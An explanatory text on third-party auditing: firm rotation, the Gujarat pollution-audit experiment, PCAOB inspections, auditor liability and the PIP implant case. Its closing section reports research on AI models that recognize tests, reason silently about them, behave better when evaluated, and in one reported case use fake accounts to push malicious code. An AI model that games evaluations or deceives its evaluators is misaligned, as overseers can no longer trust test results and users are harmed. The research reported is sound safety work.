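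Some regulators go further and make organizations change the whole audit firm. California makes organizations change the firm that verifies their greenhouse gas reports after six years. Since 2016 the EU has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change their financial auditors, usually after 10 years. The United States makes the partner in charge of an audit step down after five years but lets the company keep the firm. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, raised the idea of mandatory firm rotation in 2011 but did not adopt it.

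The evidence on forcing companies to change audit firms is mixed. Italy has required listed companies to do so since the 1970s. Mara Cameran, an accounting scholar at Bocconi University, and her co-authors found that auditors there became more cautious in the last three years before a change, perhaps because they knew that another firm would soon see their work. They also found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later, when the new auditors knew the business better. The factory study doesn't settle the matter, because all its auditors worked for the same company, and it measured only what happened when different individuals visited.

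## Who pays the auditor, who checks the auditor, and auditor liability

In most markets for third-party audits, the audited organization picks the auditor, agrees on the fee and can hire somebody else next year. Even a company that has to change its auditor every few years chooses the next one. An auditor who reports a serious problem risks losing the client, and perhaps others who hear about it.

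Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Since 2002, American law has required a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, to hire a listed company's financial auditor, but the company still pays.

A good reputation can counter an auditor's incentive to please the clients who pay her. Lenders and regulators should put more trust in an auditor known for honesty, which gives clients with nothing to hide a reason to pay her more. This works only if outsiders can tell honest auditors from lenient ones, which is hard because they rarely see what the auditor saw.

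### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The economists who more than doubled the number of pollution inspections in Gujarat also ran an experiment there, at the same time, on the private auditors that plants hired. The state's High Court introduced these audits in 1996 because it thought government inspections were failing. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a yearly report to the plant and the regulator.

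The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report, and no team could audit more than 15 plants a year. Even so, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

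The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
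- Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within two weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spot.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

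#### Readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system without telling the auditors beforehand. The results for particles in chimney gas, which are legally limited to 150 milligrams per cubic meter, show how the auditors had been cheating. The auditors reported 73 percent of readings as between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but only 19 percent of the back-checks fell in that range. They reported 7 percent as above the limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent above it.

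The back-check readings did not bunch just below the limit, which they would have done if plants had been cleaning up just enough to pass. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor who doesn't measure has no reason to invent an especially good result when a narrow pass attracts no attention.

At plants under the old system, auditors reported about 85 percent of readings across all pollutants as within the limit, while back-checks found about 56 percent. Auditors therefore falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant. Under the new system, this gap fell by roughly 80 percent, to about 5 percentage points. Some false reporting continued. For particles in chimney gas, auditors still reported 39 percent of readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

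By the second year, 15 audit firms were auditing plants under both the old and new systems. These firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system. The improvement therefore did not come from honest firms volunteering for the new system.

#### Less pollution at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants in both groups. Because pollutants are measured in different units, they expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

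The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the ones furthest above it. As in the inspection experiment, the regulator acted mainly against extreme violators, so honest reports changed the behavior only of plants that had reason to fear punishment. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70 percent of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

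The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the fall, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings. They argue that those readings are genuine because the same plants had been dirty before.

#### Which change did the work

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample of 473 plants was too small to split further and still produce useful estimates. The researchers also thought that some of the changes would fail alone. An auditor could pocket a higher fee and keep inventing readings if there were no back-checks. Even with back-checks, she would still want a reputation for leniency if auditors were not randomly assigned.

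Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell steadily during the first year as the plants cleaned up. It jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus for auditors began, while reported pollution under the old system stayed flat. This suggests the bonus made auditors more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time.

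The evidence that back-checks helped on their own is weaker. Auditors working under the old system became more accurate after the researchers back-checked one of their plants, apparently because they realized it could happen again.

Under both systems, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could still run its cleaning equipment just for the day of the audit. In any one year, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit, and the worst polluters may have been among them. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors in time. A regulator could respond by checking the back-checkers' work, at further cost.

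The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, against estimated benefits of $7,300, though the researchers call both figures tentative. In January 2015 the state regulator adopted random assignment and a second check of auditors' work, according to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the study.

### Inspecting the auditors

The United States let companies keep choosing their own auditors but set up a regulator to check those auditors. Until 2002, audit firms reviewed each other. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which did limited inspections of the four largest firms in 2003 and began full inspections in 2004.

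Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, looked for the effect in share prices. Investors who trust a company's figures should react more strongly when its profits are higher or lower than expected. The researchers estimated the strength of the reaction, b, from

share return over three days = a + b × (actual profit − forecast profit)

They compared American companies with foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect. After inspections began, b rose by almost 20 percent for the American companies relative to the others. A surprise that used to move a share price by 5 percent would now move it by nearly 6. They found a similar rise among clients of small audit firms, which the PCAOB inspected at different times over three years. The study cannot separate inspections from the new penalties and audit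 standards that came with them, and it measures what investors believed, which is not the same as how good the audits were. (Two of the three researchers had held positions at the PCAOB.)

Some governments did not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compared those auditors with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began.

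Inspections also seem to change what auditors do when inspectors concentrate on a particular problem. From 2010, the PCAOB told its inspectors to look harder at audits of internal controls, the safeguards a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) found that audit firms with more deficiencies in this area went on to judge more clients' controls inadequate, including those of more clients whose accounts were wrong. Their fees also rose, which suggests they were doing more work. Research in other countries is less clear. *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (Carson, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2025) studied audit regulators worldwide over 20 years and found some improvement in audit quality, but the result depended on the measure of quality and the design of the comparison.

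#### Checking the file or checking the facts

PCAOB inspectors read the auditor's file and interview the people who did the work, but they don't back-check the audit by, for example, recounting the client's stock. A "deficiency" means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for her opinion, which may still have been right. Of 4,668 audits that the PCAOB inspected at the largest firms between 2009 and 2022, about 31 percent were deficient, but fewer than 1 percent led the client to correct its accounts in a major way, according to an industry analysis published by NACD, an association of company directors. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* gives a similar figure for 2025, when one audit in 312 led to a correction.

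The audit industry may be partly right to take these figures as evidence that deficiencies rarely matter. But companies correct their accounts only when somebody finds the error, and an auditor who did too little work is less likely to have found it. The Gujarat researchers avoided this problem by measuring the pollution themselves.

An audit firm that knows which files inspectors will read can alter them beforehand. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, charged KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, with altering past audit work after receiving stolen information about coming inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The scheme had substantially improved the firm's inspection results, according to a lawyer's commentary on the case, Moreno's *Accounting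 Firm Settles SEC Charges of Using Stolen Data*. Inspecting finished audits chosen at random or by risk therefore keeps a firm honest only as long as the choice stays secret.

A regulator can also come under pressure. Ernst & Young's share of deficient audits fell from 37 percent in the 2023 inspections to 5 percent in 2025. Firms get 30 days to contest a draft report, and the law keeps their objections confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the PCAOB dropped findings. A former PCAOB lawyer points out on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work for Ernst & Young, but he admits that any suspicion of interference is speculation. The PCAOB's staff reported in October 2026 that audits had kept improving across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*).

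That June, the board had proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

### Who can sue an auditor

Auditor liability lets people harmed by a bad audit sue the auditor without a regulator's permission. How much this deters bad audits depends on who may sue, what they have to prove and how much they can collect.

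The client can nearly always sue, because it has a contract with the auditor, but its managers may have wanted the lenient report. Investors, lenders or patients are the people most likely to be hurt, and they have no contract with the auditor. Courts have hesitated to let them sue for carelessness. A lender named Ultramares sued the accountants Touche, Niven over a balance sheet that made a bankrupt rubber importer look solvent. In 1931 Benjamin Cardozo, New York's chief judge, refused to expose auditors to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". English law is similarly restrictive. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditor owes no duty of care to investors who use the accounts to decide whether to buy its shares. Many American states now take a middle position and let people sue if the auditor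 knew that they, or a small group like them, would rely on the report.

Under negligence, claimants must show that the auditor took less care than a competent auditor would have. Under strict liability, the auditor pays whenever the report was wrong and caused a loss, however careful she was. Legislators seldom impose strict liability on auditors, but some rules come closer to it. When a company sells new shares in the United States, buyers can sue the auditor who certified its accounts, and the auditor must prove that she was careful. Investors who trade the shares later and sue under the main federal anti-fraud rule must show that the auditor knew the accounts were false or was reckless about it.

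Claimants usually also have to prove reliance, meaning that they acted on the audit. Few small investors read audit reports. Since 1988, American courts have generally presumed reliance for widely traded shares, on the theory that the price reflects what the company has published. Buyers of newly issued shares usually don't have to prove reliance.

Some countries cap the damages auditors can owe. Germany's cap for auditors of listed companies was 4 million euros when the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 with 1.9 billion euros missing. The next year, parliament raised the cap to 16 million euros and removed it for gross negligence.

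### When extra checking pays

Suppose an auditor could spend an extra week checking a client, at a cost of $40,000. The extra checks would cut the chance that she misses a serious error from 5 percent to 2 percent. If she misses one, investors lose $10 million. The checks are worthwhile for society because they prevent expected losses of 3 percent of $10 million, or $300,000.

The auditor compares the cost with what she expects to pay in damages. She does the checks if

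(m₀ − m₁) × s × D > k

where m₀ and m₁ are the chances of missing an error without and with the extra checks, s is the chance that investors sue and win, D is what she would then pay, and k is the cost of the checks. If investors win one time in five, the left side is 0.03 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $60,000. That is more than $40,000, so she does the checks. If the law caps damages at $4 million, the left side falls to $24,000 and she skips them.

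Insurance can have the same effect as a cap. If an insurer pays three-quarters of any damages and charges every auditor the same premium, an auditor's own share of the expected saving from careful work is only $15,000. The insurer bears the rest of the loss, so it has a reason to fix this. It can ask how auditors work and charge careful ones less, or refuse to cover careless ones. How much liability still encourages insured auditors to be careful depends on how well insurers can tell the two apart.

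The auditor's incentive to do the extra checks also depends on whether she is liable only for negligence or strictly liable. Suppose courts treat the checks as part of ordinary care. Under negligence, an auditor who does them pays nothing even if she misses an error, so she avoids the whole expected cost of 0.05 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $100,000. That is a stronger incentive than the $60,000 under strict liability, but it applies only to checks that a court knows to ask about. Under strict liability, she gains from any check that catches errors, including one nobody has thought of yet. However, she also pays $40,000 on average for errors she could not reasonably have caught, and passes this on in her fee.

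### What happened when liability changed

Researchers can't randomly assign liability, but governments have changed it several times. In 1995 the US Congress made securities lawsuits harder to bring by passing the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which required investors to present specific facts suggesting intent or recklessness before they could demand internal documents. The act also ended the rule that an auditor could be liable for the whole loss when the company had gone bankrupt, except for auditors who knowingly took part in the fraud.

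Auditors seem to have become more lenient after the reform. In a 2001 study of companies that went bankrupt, Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan found that, allowing for the companies' financial condition, the auditor's last report was less likely than before to have warned that the company might fail. Two years later, Ho Young Lee and Vivek Mande reported that clients of the six largest audit firms had begun to make more use of accounting choices that raised their reported profits. The formula predicts both results when s and D fall.

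Neither study had a comparison group of American auditors unaffected by the reform. The late 1990s were also a boom, when a warning may have looked needlessly harsh. In addition, the Supreme Court had already ruled in 1994 that investors could not sue people who only assisted a fraud. Geiger and Raghunandan, with Dasaratha Rama, later found that warnings became more common again after Enron's collapse, although Congress had not restored the old rules on lawsuits, so apparently publicity and the threat of regulation can matter too. *Do PCAOB Inspections Change the Effect of Litigation Risk on Audit Quality?* reports that under PCAOB inspection, auditors worry more about the regulator and less about lawsuits.

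In Britain, partners in audit firms used to be personally liable for the firm's debts, so a partner could lose her house over one disastrous audit. Since 2001 firms have been able to become limited-liability partnerships, which protect partners' personal assets from claims over a colleague's work. The largest firms converted within about two years. A 2012 study by Clive Lennox and Bing Li found no evidence that audits got worse after firms converted.

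That is a weaker test of liability than it sounds, because the firm could still lose everything it owned, and each partner could still lose her stake and her job. Converting made a difference only if a claim exceeded the firm's assets and insurance, which almost never happens to a large firm. The effect of converting is also hard to separate from the effect of the alarm that Enron caused in the same years.

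China instead increased auditors' liability. Most of its large audit firms were limited companies until 2010, when the government began pushing them to become partnerships in which a partner who causes a loss through gross negligence has unlimited liability. In *Legal Liability, Government Intervention, and Auditor Behavior* (2017), He, Pan and Tian found that auditors became more likely to qualify their opinions after their firms converted. Firth, Mo and Wong had earlier found that partnerships gave more critical opinions than limited companies, but firms could choose their form then, and more cautious auditors may have chosen partnership. The later result is more convincing because the government set a deadline for converting, though Chinese regulators were also tightening their supervision in those years. The increase also doesn't show that audits became more accurate, since a qualified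 opinion can be wrong.

Together, these studies suggest that auditors respond to legal changes that affect cases they can easily imagine, such as a lawsuit over a client's bankruptcy, but respond little to changes that affect only rare catastrophes.

### The breast-implant certificate

All of this evidence comes from financial auditing. The best-known case outside finance is Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants around the world. European law required an independent certifier to approve the manufacturer's quality system, and PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection firm. For years, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French regulators found out in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. The company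 went bankrupt, and in 2013 a French court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. According to the EU's Court of Justice, it never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. Mas told the police that TÜV gave about ten days' notice and that his staff used the time to hide the evidence. PIP's purchase records would have shown that it was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

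The women could recover little from a bankrupt manufacturer, so thousands of them sued the certifier, TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought 40,000 euros. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, and had to act only if something suggested that a product might break the rules. The court left damages to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that TÜV had any reason for suspicion. Under this rule, a certifier that checks less is also less likely to find evidence that would require it to act.

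In 2020 the same German court held, in a suit by a health insurer, that a careless certifier could in principle owe damages for patients' injuries, and sent the case back to a lower court. After some contradictory rulings in France, the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and was liable to many of the women. TÜV has always maintained that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it too.

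Legislators responded faster than the courts. Under a 2017 regulation, European certifiers must visit medical device manufacturers without notice at least once every five years and must carry liability insurance. PIP was buying and storing the wrong gel for years, so almost any visit without ten days' notice could have exposed it. But one surprise visit in five years would only weakly deter a violation that staff can stop in a day.

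### Objections to liability

#### Auditors will protect themselves with warnings

An auditor can reduce her exposure by checking more, but adding a paragraph of warnings is cheaper. In the example above, suppose that a standard warning costs nothing and makes investors half as likely to win, which saves her $50,000 in expected damages. The extra checks would then save her only another $30,000, less than they cost, so she skips them.

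There is some evidence that auditors do this. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, used confidential PCAOB data and found that audits with a warning that the client might fail were more likely to have deficiencies, which he calls a "disclaimer effect". His finding also weakens any study that treats more warnings as a sign of better audits, including those of the 1995 reform and the Chinese partnerships.

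One response is to ask auditors for statements too specific to hedge. The Gujarat auditors had to report a number for each pollutant, and the back-check showed whether it was right. Back-checks can also be used to penalize auditors for being too harsh. Damages seldom do this, because a company that loses a loan over an unfair warning has trouble winning a lawsuit. Courts can help by refusing to let a general warning protect an auditor who knew about a specific problem.

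#### Auditors will refuse the riskiest clients

The clients most in need of a good audit are also the most likely to get their auditor sued. Suppose a chaotic company has a 20 percent chance of a serious error that the auditor will miss even after careful work. With the same odds and damages as before, she will pay $400,000 on average. She will either charge for that or turn the company away, and the company may end up with an auditor who has little to lose.

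An auditor's refusal to take a client is partly useful, because outsiders learn something about the company from it. If the law forbids an organization to operate without an audit, being unable to find an auditor works like a failed inspection. The danger is that a poor auditor will accept a company that others have refused, so liability needs to be combined with a minimum standard for who may audit. The law that created the PCAOB seems to have helped with this. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* cites earlier research by Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, which found that the law pushed small, low-quality audit firms out of the market. A regulator could also assign auditors to risky clients at random and pay them a fee that covers the risk, as the Gujarat experiment did.

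#### Damages can exceed the auditor's assets

An auditor cannot pay more than it has. If the firm in the example has only $5 million, including its insurance, the extra checks are worth $30,000 to it, so it skips them even though it would legally owe $10 million. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof". Kangmei, a Chinese drug company, had faked much of the cash it reported. In 2021 a court in Guangzhou held its auditor jointly liable for all of the roughly 2.5 billion yuan ($385 million) owed to some 52,000 investors, which was far more than the audit firm could pay.

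Compulsory insurance raises the amount available for damages, provided that insurers adjust their premiums to how carefully the firm works. Regulators can also use penalties that do not depend on the firm's wealth, such as a ban on auditing. The threat of a ban is less credible against a very large firm. After a criminal case destroyed Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, in 2002, only four large firms were left to audit nearly all big companies. Three years later the Justice Department settled a tax-fraud case against KPMG for $456 million instead of prosecuting the firm. Banning an individual partner is easier, and it hurts her as much as closing the whole firm would.

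#### Some harms are too slow or too widely spread for a lawsuit

A person with asthma in Ahmedabad could not show which of several hundred chimneys had made her ill, let alone which auditor had faked a reading. If a suit has a 1 percent chance of success, the extra checks in the example are worth only $3,000 to the auditor. Even when victims know who harmed them, a case can take many years. Some women with PIP implants waited more than a decade after the scandal for a court to hold the certifier liable, and the auditors who had visited the factory may have left their jobs long before then.

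Collective lawsuits help when the harm is spread over many people who can each prove a small loss, as in the Kangmei case, where an investor-protection body sued on behalf of everyone who did not opt out. They don't help when nobody can trace the harm to its source, and back-checks work better in those cases because they don't require a victim. The Gujarat engineers compared readings within two weeks of an audit, and the auditor lost money for an inaccurate report whether or not anyone had fallen ill. A back-check would also have caught PIP, since a laboratory could have tested a few implants bought from a hospital. But somebody has to fund back-checks, and they work only for facts that a second person can measure again.

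## Testing AI models that can recognize a test

A back-check of an AI model is easy, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the test. But it helps only if it can reveal errors in the first result. If the model behaves better whenever it takes a conversation for a test, the developer's result and the back-check will agree, and both will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model has this ability and responds differently in tests, every test is like an announced inspection. A hospital needs days to clear its corridors and train its staff, but a model can adjust within a single answer, so testing it without notice doesn't help. Volkswagen's cars also detected emissions tests and changed how they ran, but engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a model can learn to behave this way in training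 without anyone intending it.

Suppose that a model never breaks its rules when it takes a conversation for a test, and breaks them in a fraction b of all other conversations. If it takes a share g of conversations for tests, an observer will see violations in a fraction

b × (1 − g)

Suppose a model commits violations in 10 percent of the conversations it believes are ordinary and in none of those it believes are tests. If it recognizes 99 percent of tests and mistakes 5 percent of ordinary conversations for tests, evaluators will see violations in 0.1 percent of tests, while users will see them in 9.5 percent of conversations, a rate 95 times higher.

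That example is a worst case for what a model does when it recognizes a test. Real models can recognize a test without saying so, and recognizing one does not always change their behavior.

### How well models recognize tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured test recognition in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They worked with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The team collected 746 transcripts of models' conversations and work sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about whether each one was a test. A transcript's score is the share of the model's answers that were "test".

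The team then calculated each model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. For example, suppose two test transcripts score 0.8 and 0.6, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The test transcript scores higher in three of the four possible pairs and ties in the fourth, so the AUROC is 3.5 / 4, or about 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

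The 12 models' scores ranged from 0.76, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three big American model families, the newest model scored highest. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83, for example, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. All three companies have since released newer models, which probably score higher.

Asking a model whether a transcript is a test may make it more inclined to say yes. AUROC mostly avoids this problem because it depends only on how the scores are ranked, and raising them all equally doesn't change the ranking. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That reasoning assumes models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

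The team also found bias in how earlier researchers had measured recognition. Researchers usually gather real conversations from several models. When six models judged one another's real conversations, all six rated the ones with a Claude model as the most realistic. Which model had written the replies explained 11.25 percent of the variation in scores, though it should explain none. A model can therefore move up or down the ranking depending on which models' conversations the researchers collected. The team recommends using conversations from the same family as the model being tested, or adjusting the scores when there are too few of those.

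The wording of the questions caused the other bias. Questions that worked well for one model worked badly for others, and using the same set for every model understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models. The team therefore chose the questions separately for each model. The published range reflects that choice but not the adjustment for who wrote the conversations, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two models means little.

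Small models are much worse at recognizing tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models, which anyone can download. Of these, 24 did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size went with a rise of only about 0.07. The best score fell to 0.622 when the researchers controlled for the style of the prompts, so part of what looks like recognition is a reaction to style. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that larger Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels in a few months.

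### Recognizing a test without saying so

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators search it for remarks about being in a test. These remarks are a poor guide to what the model has recognized. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models as they processed prompts. In every model, a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Each model then received 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, three times each, and at least 93.9 percent of every model's answers contained no sign of suspicion. Prompts that produced more test-like internal activity did not draw noticeably more remarks, and the correlation between the two never reached 0.19.

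*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports on tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for scheming, meaning covert action against the developer's wishes. The model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in only 26.8 percent of the transcripts, but when asked about them afterward, the model classified 99.99 percent as tests.

This makes a drop in such remarks hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found them in 16 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less often.

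Suspicion can also be so frequent that it undermines the test. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it. But to learn whether suspicion changes behavior, evaluators need cases without suspicion for comparison, and 500 runs would give them only about 20, which may be unusual in other ways. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

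Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about its own tests. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

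Anthropic also uses tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts, these tools linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, reports these figures and criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how those choices changed, or by how much. The direction of the change matters because a model that becomes more careful in tests will look safer than it is, while one that treats a test as a game without consequences may look more dangerous than it is.

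### Whether behavior changes

An AI evaluator has an advantage over a hospital inspector because she can run a model many times from exactly the same state, whereas an inspector cannot observe a hospital twice under identical conditions. The evaluator can give the model the same request with and without a statement that it is being tested.

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, tested four open models in English and five Indian languages. When a note said that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation, the models' refusal rate for harmful requests was 13.8 percentage points higher than without a note. Refusals rose in every model and every language. They also rose for harmless requests, but only by 3.9 points. A note saying that responses were logged to improve the product raised refusals of harmful requests by just 2.5 points, so the mention of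 a safety test accounted for most of the increase.

These models would look safer in a test they recognized than they are in ordinary use. But the comparison was with requests that had no note, and a note stressing that the request was real might also have made the models more careful. Nayan and colleagues tried both kinds of note on 35 models. Without a note, the models complied with 18.0 percent of harmful requests on average. This fell to 13.2 percent when a note said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 percent when it said that the situation was real. So part of the effect may come from any hint that the answer matters, not only from a hint that the model is being tested.

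Models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Behavior changed significantly in only 21 of 140 combinations of model and note. Qwen2-7B complied with 30 percentage points more of the harmful requests when a note called the situation hypothetical. Nayan and colleagues also tested 15 correlations among their measures of recognition, behavior and internal control, and only one was significant. A developer's report of a low recognition score is therefore weak evidence that its model behaves the same in tests and in use.

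The effect can be much larger in the newest models. In another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a task with a tempting shortcut to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

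Researchers have also changed a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity while it works. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced that behavior. OpenAI accepts that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

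Other studies found small effects. Garg and colleagues cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who found that suspicion a model puts into words has limited effect on its behavior. They also cite a 2025 study of 25 models by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five showed a gap of more than 1 percent in how often they complied. The finding about voiced suspicion doesn't rule out a large effect from recognition, because models often recognize a test without mentioning it. Runs with and without a remark may look alike because the model recognized the test in both.

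*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed them in the opposite direction. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. These results are consistent with models acting on a guess about what the test is for, and often guessing wrong.

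A model can also behave badly because it takes the situation for a test. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software that other people relied on. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the episode in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team advises evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

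Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in these tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. In its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved that, it would no longer matter whether Claude recognized a test, but evaluators would have to confirm that the training had worked by using tests that Claude might recognize.

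### Secret and refreshed questions

Some defenses against hospitals preparing for inspections also work against AI developers preparing for tests. In a held-out test, the evaluator keeps the questions secret from the developer so that nobody can train a model on them. This prevents the score inflation that researchers found in school tests, where gains on a familiar test did not carry over to another.

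An evaluator who tests an unreleased model on the developer's computers has to send the questions there, and the developer can record them. She therefore has to keep writing new ones, which makes scores hard to compare over time. Testing an older model can show roughly how much the difficulty has changed. Suppose a new model scores 90 percent on last year's questions and 70 percent on this year's, while a model whose training ended before either set existed scores 60 and 55 percent. This year's questions are therefore about 5 points harder, and the remaining 15 points of the new model's gap probably come from exposure to last year's questions.

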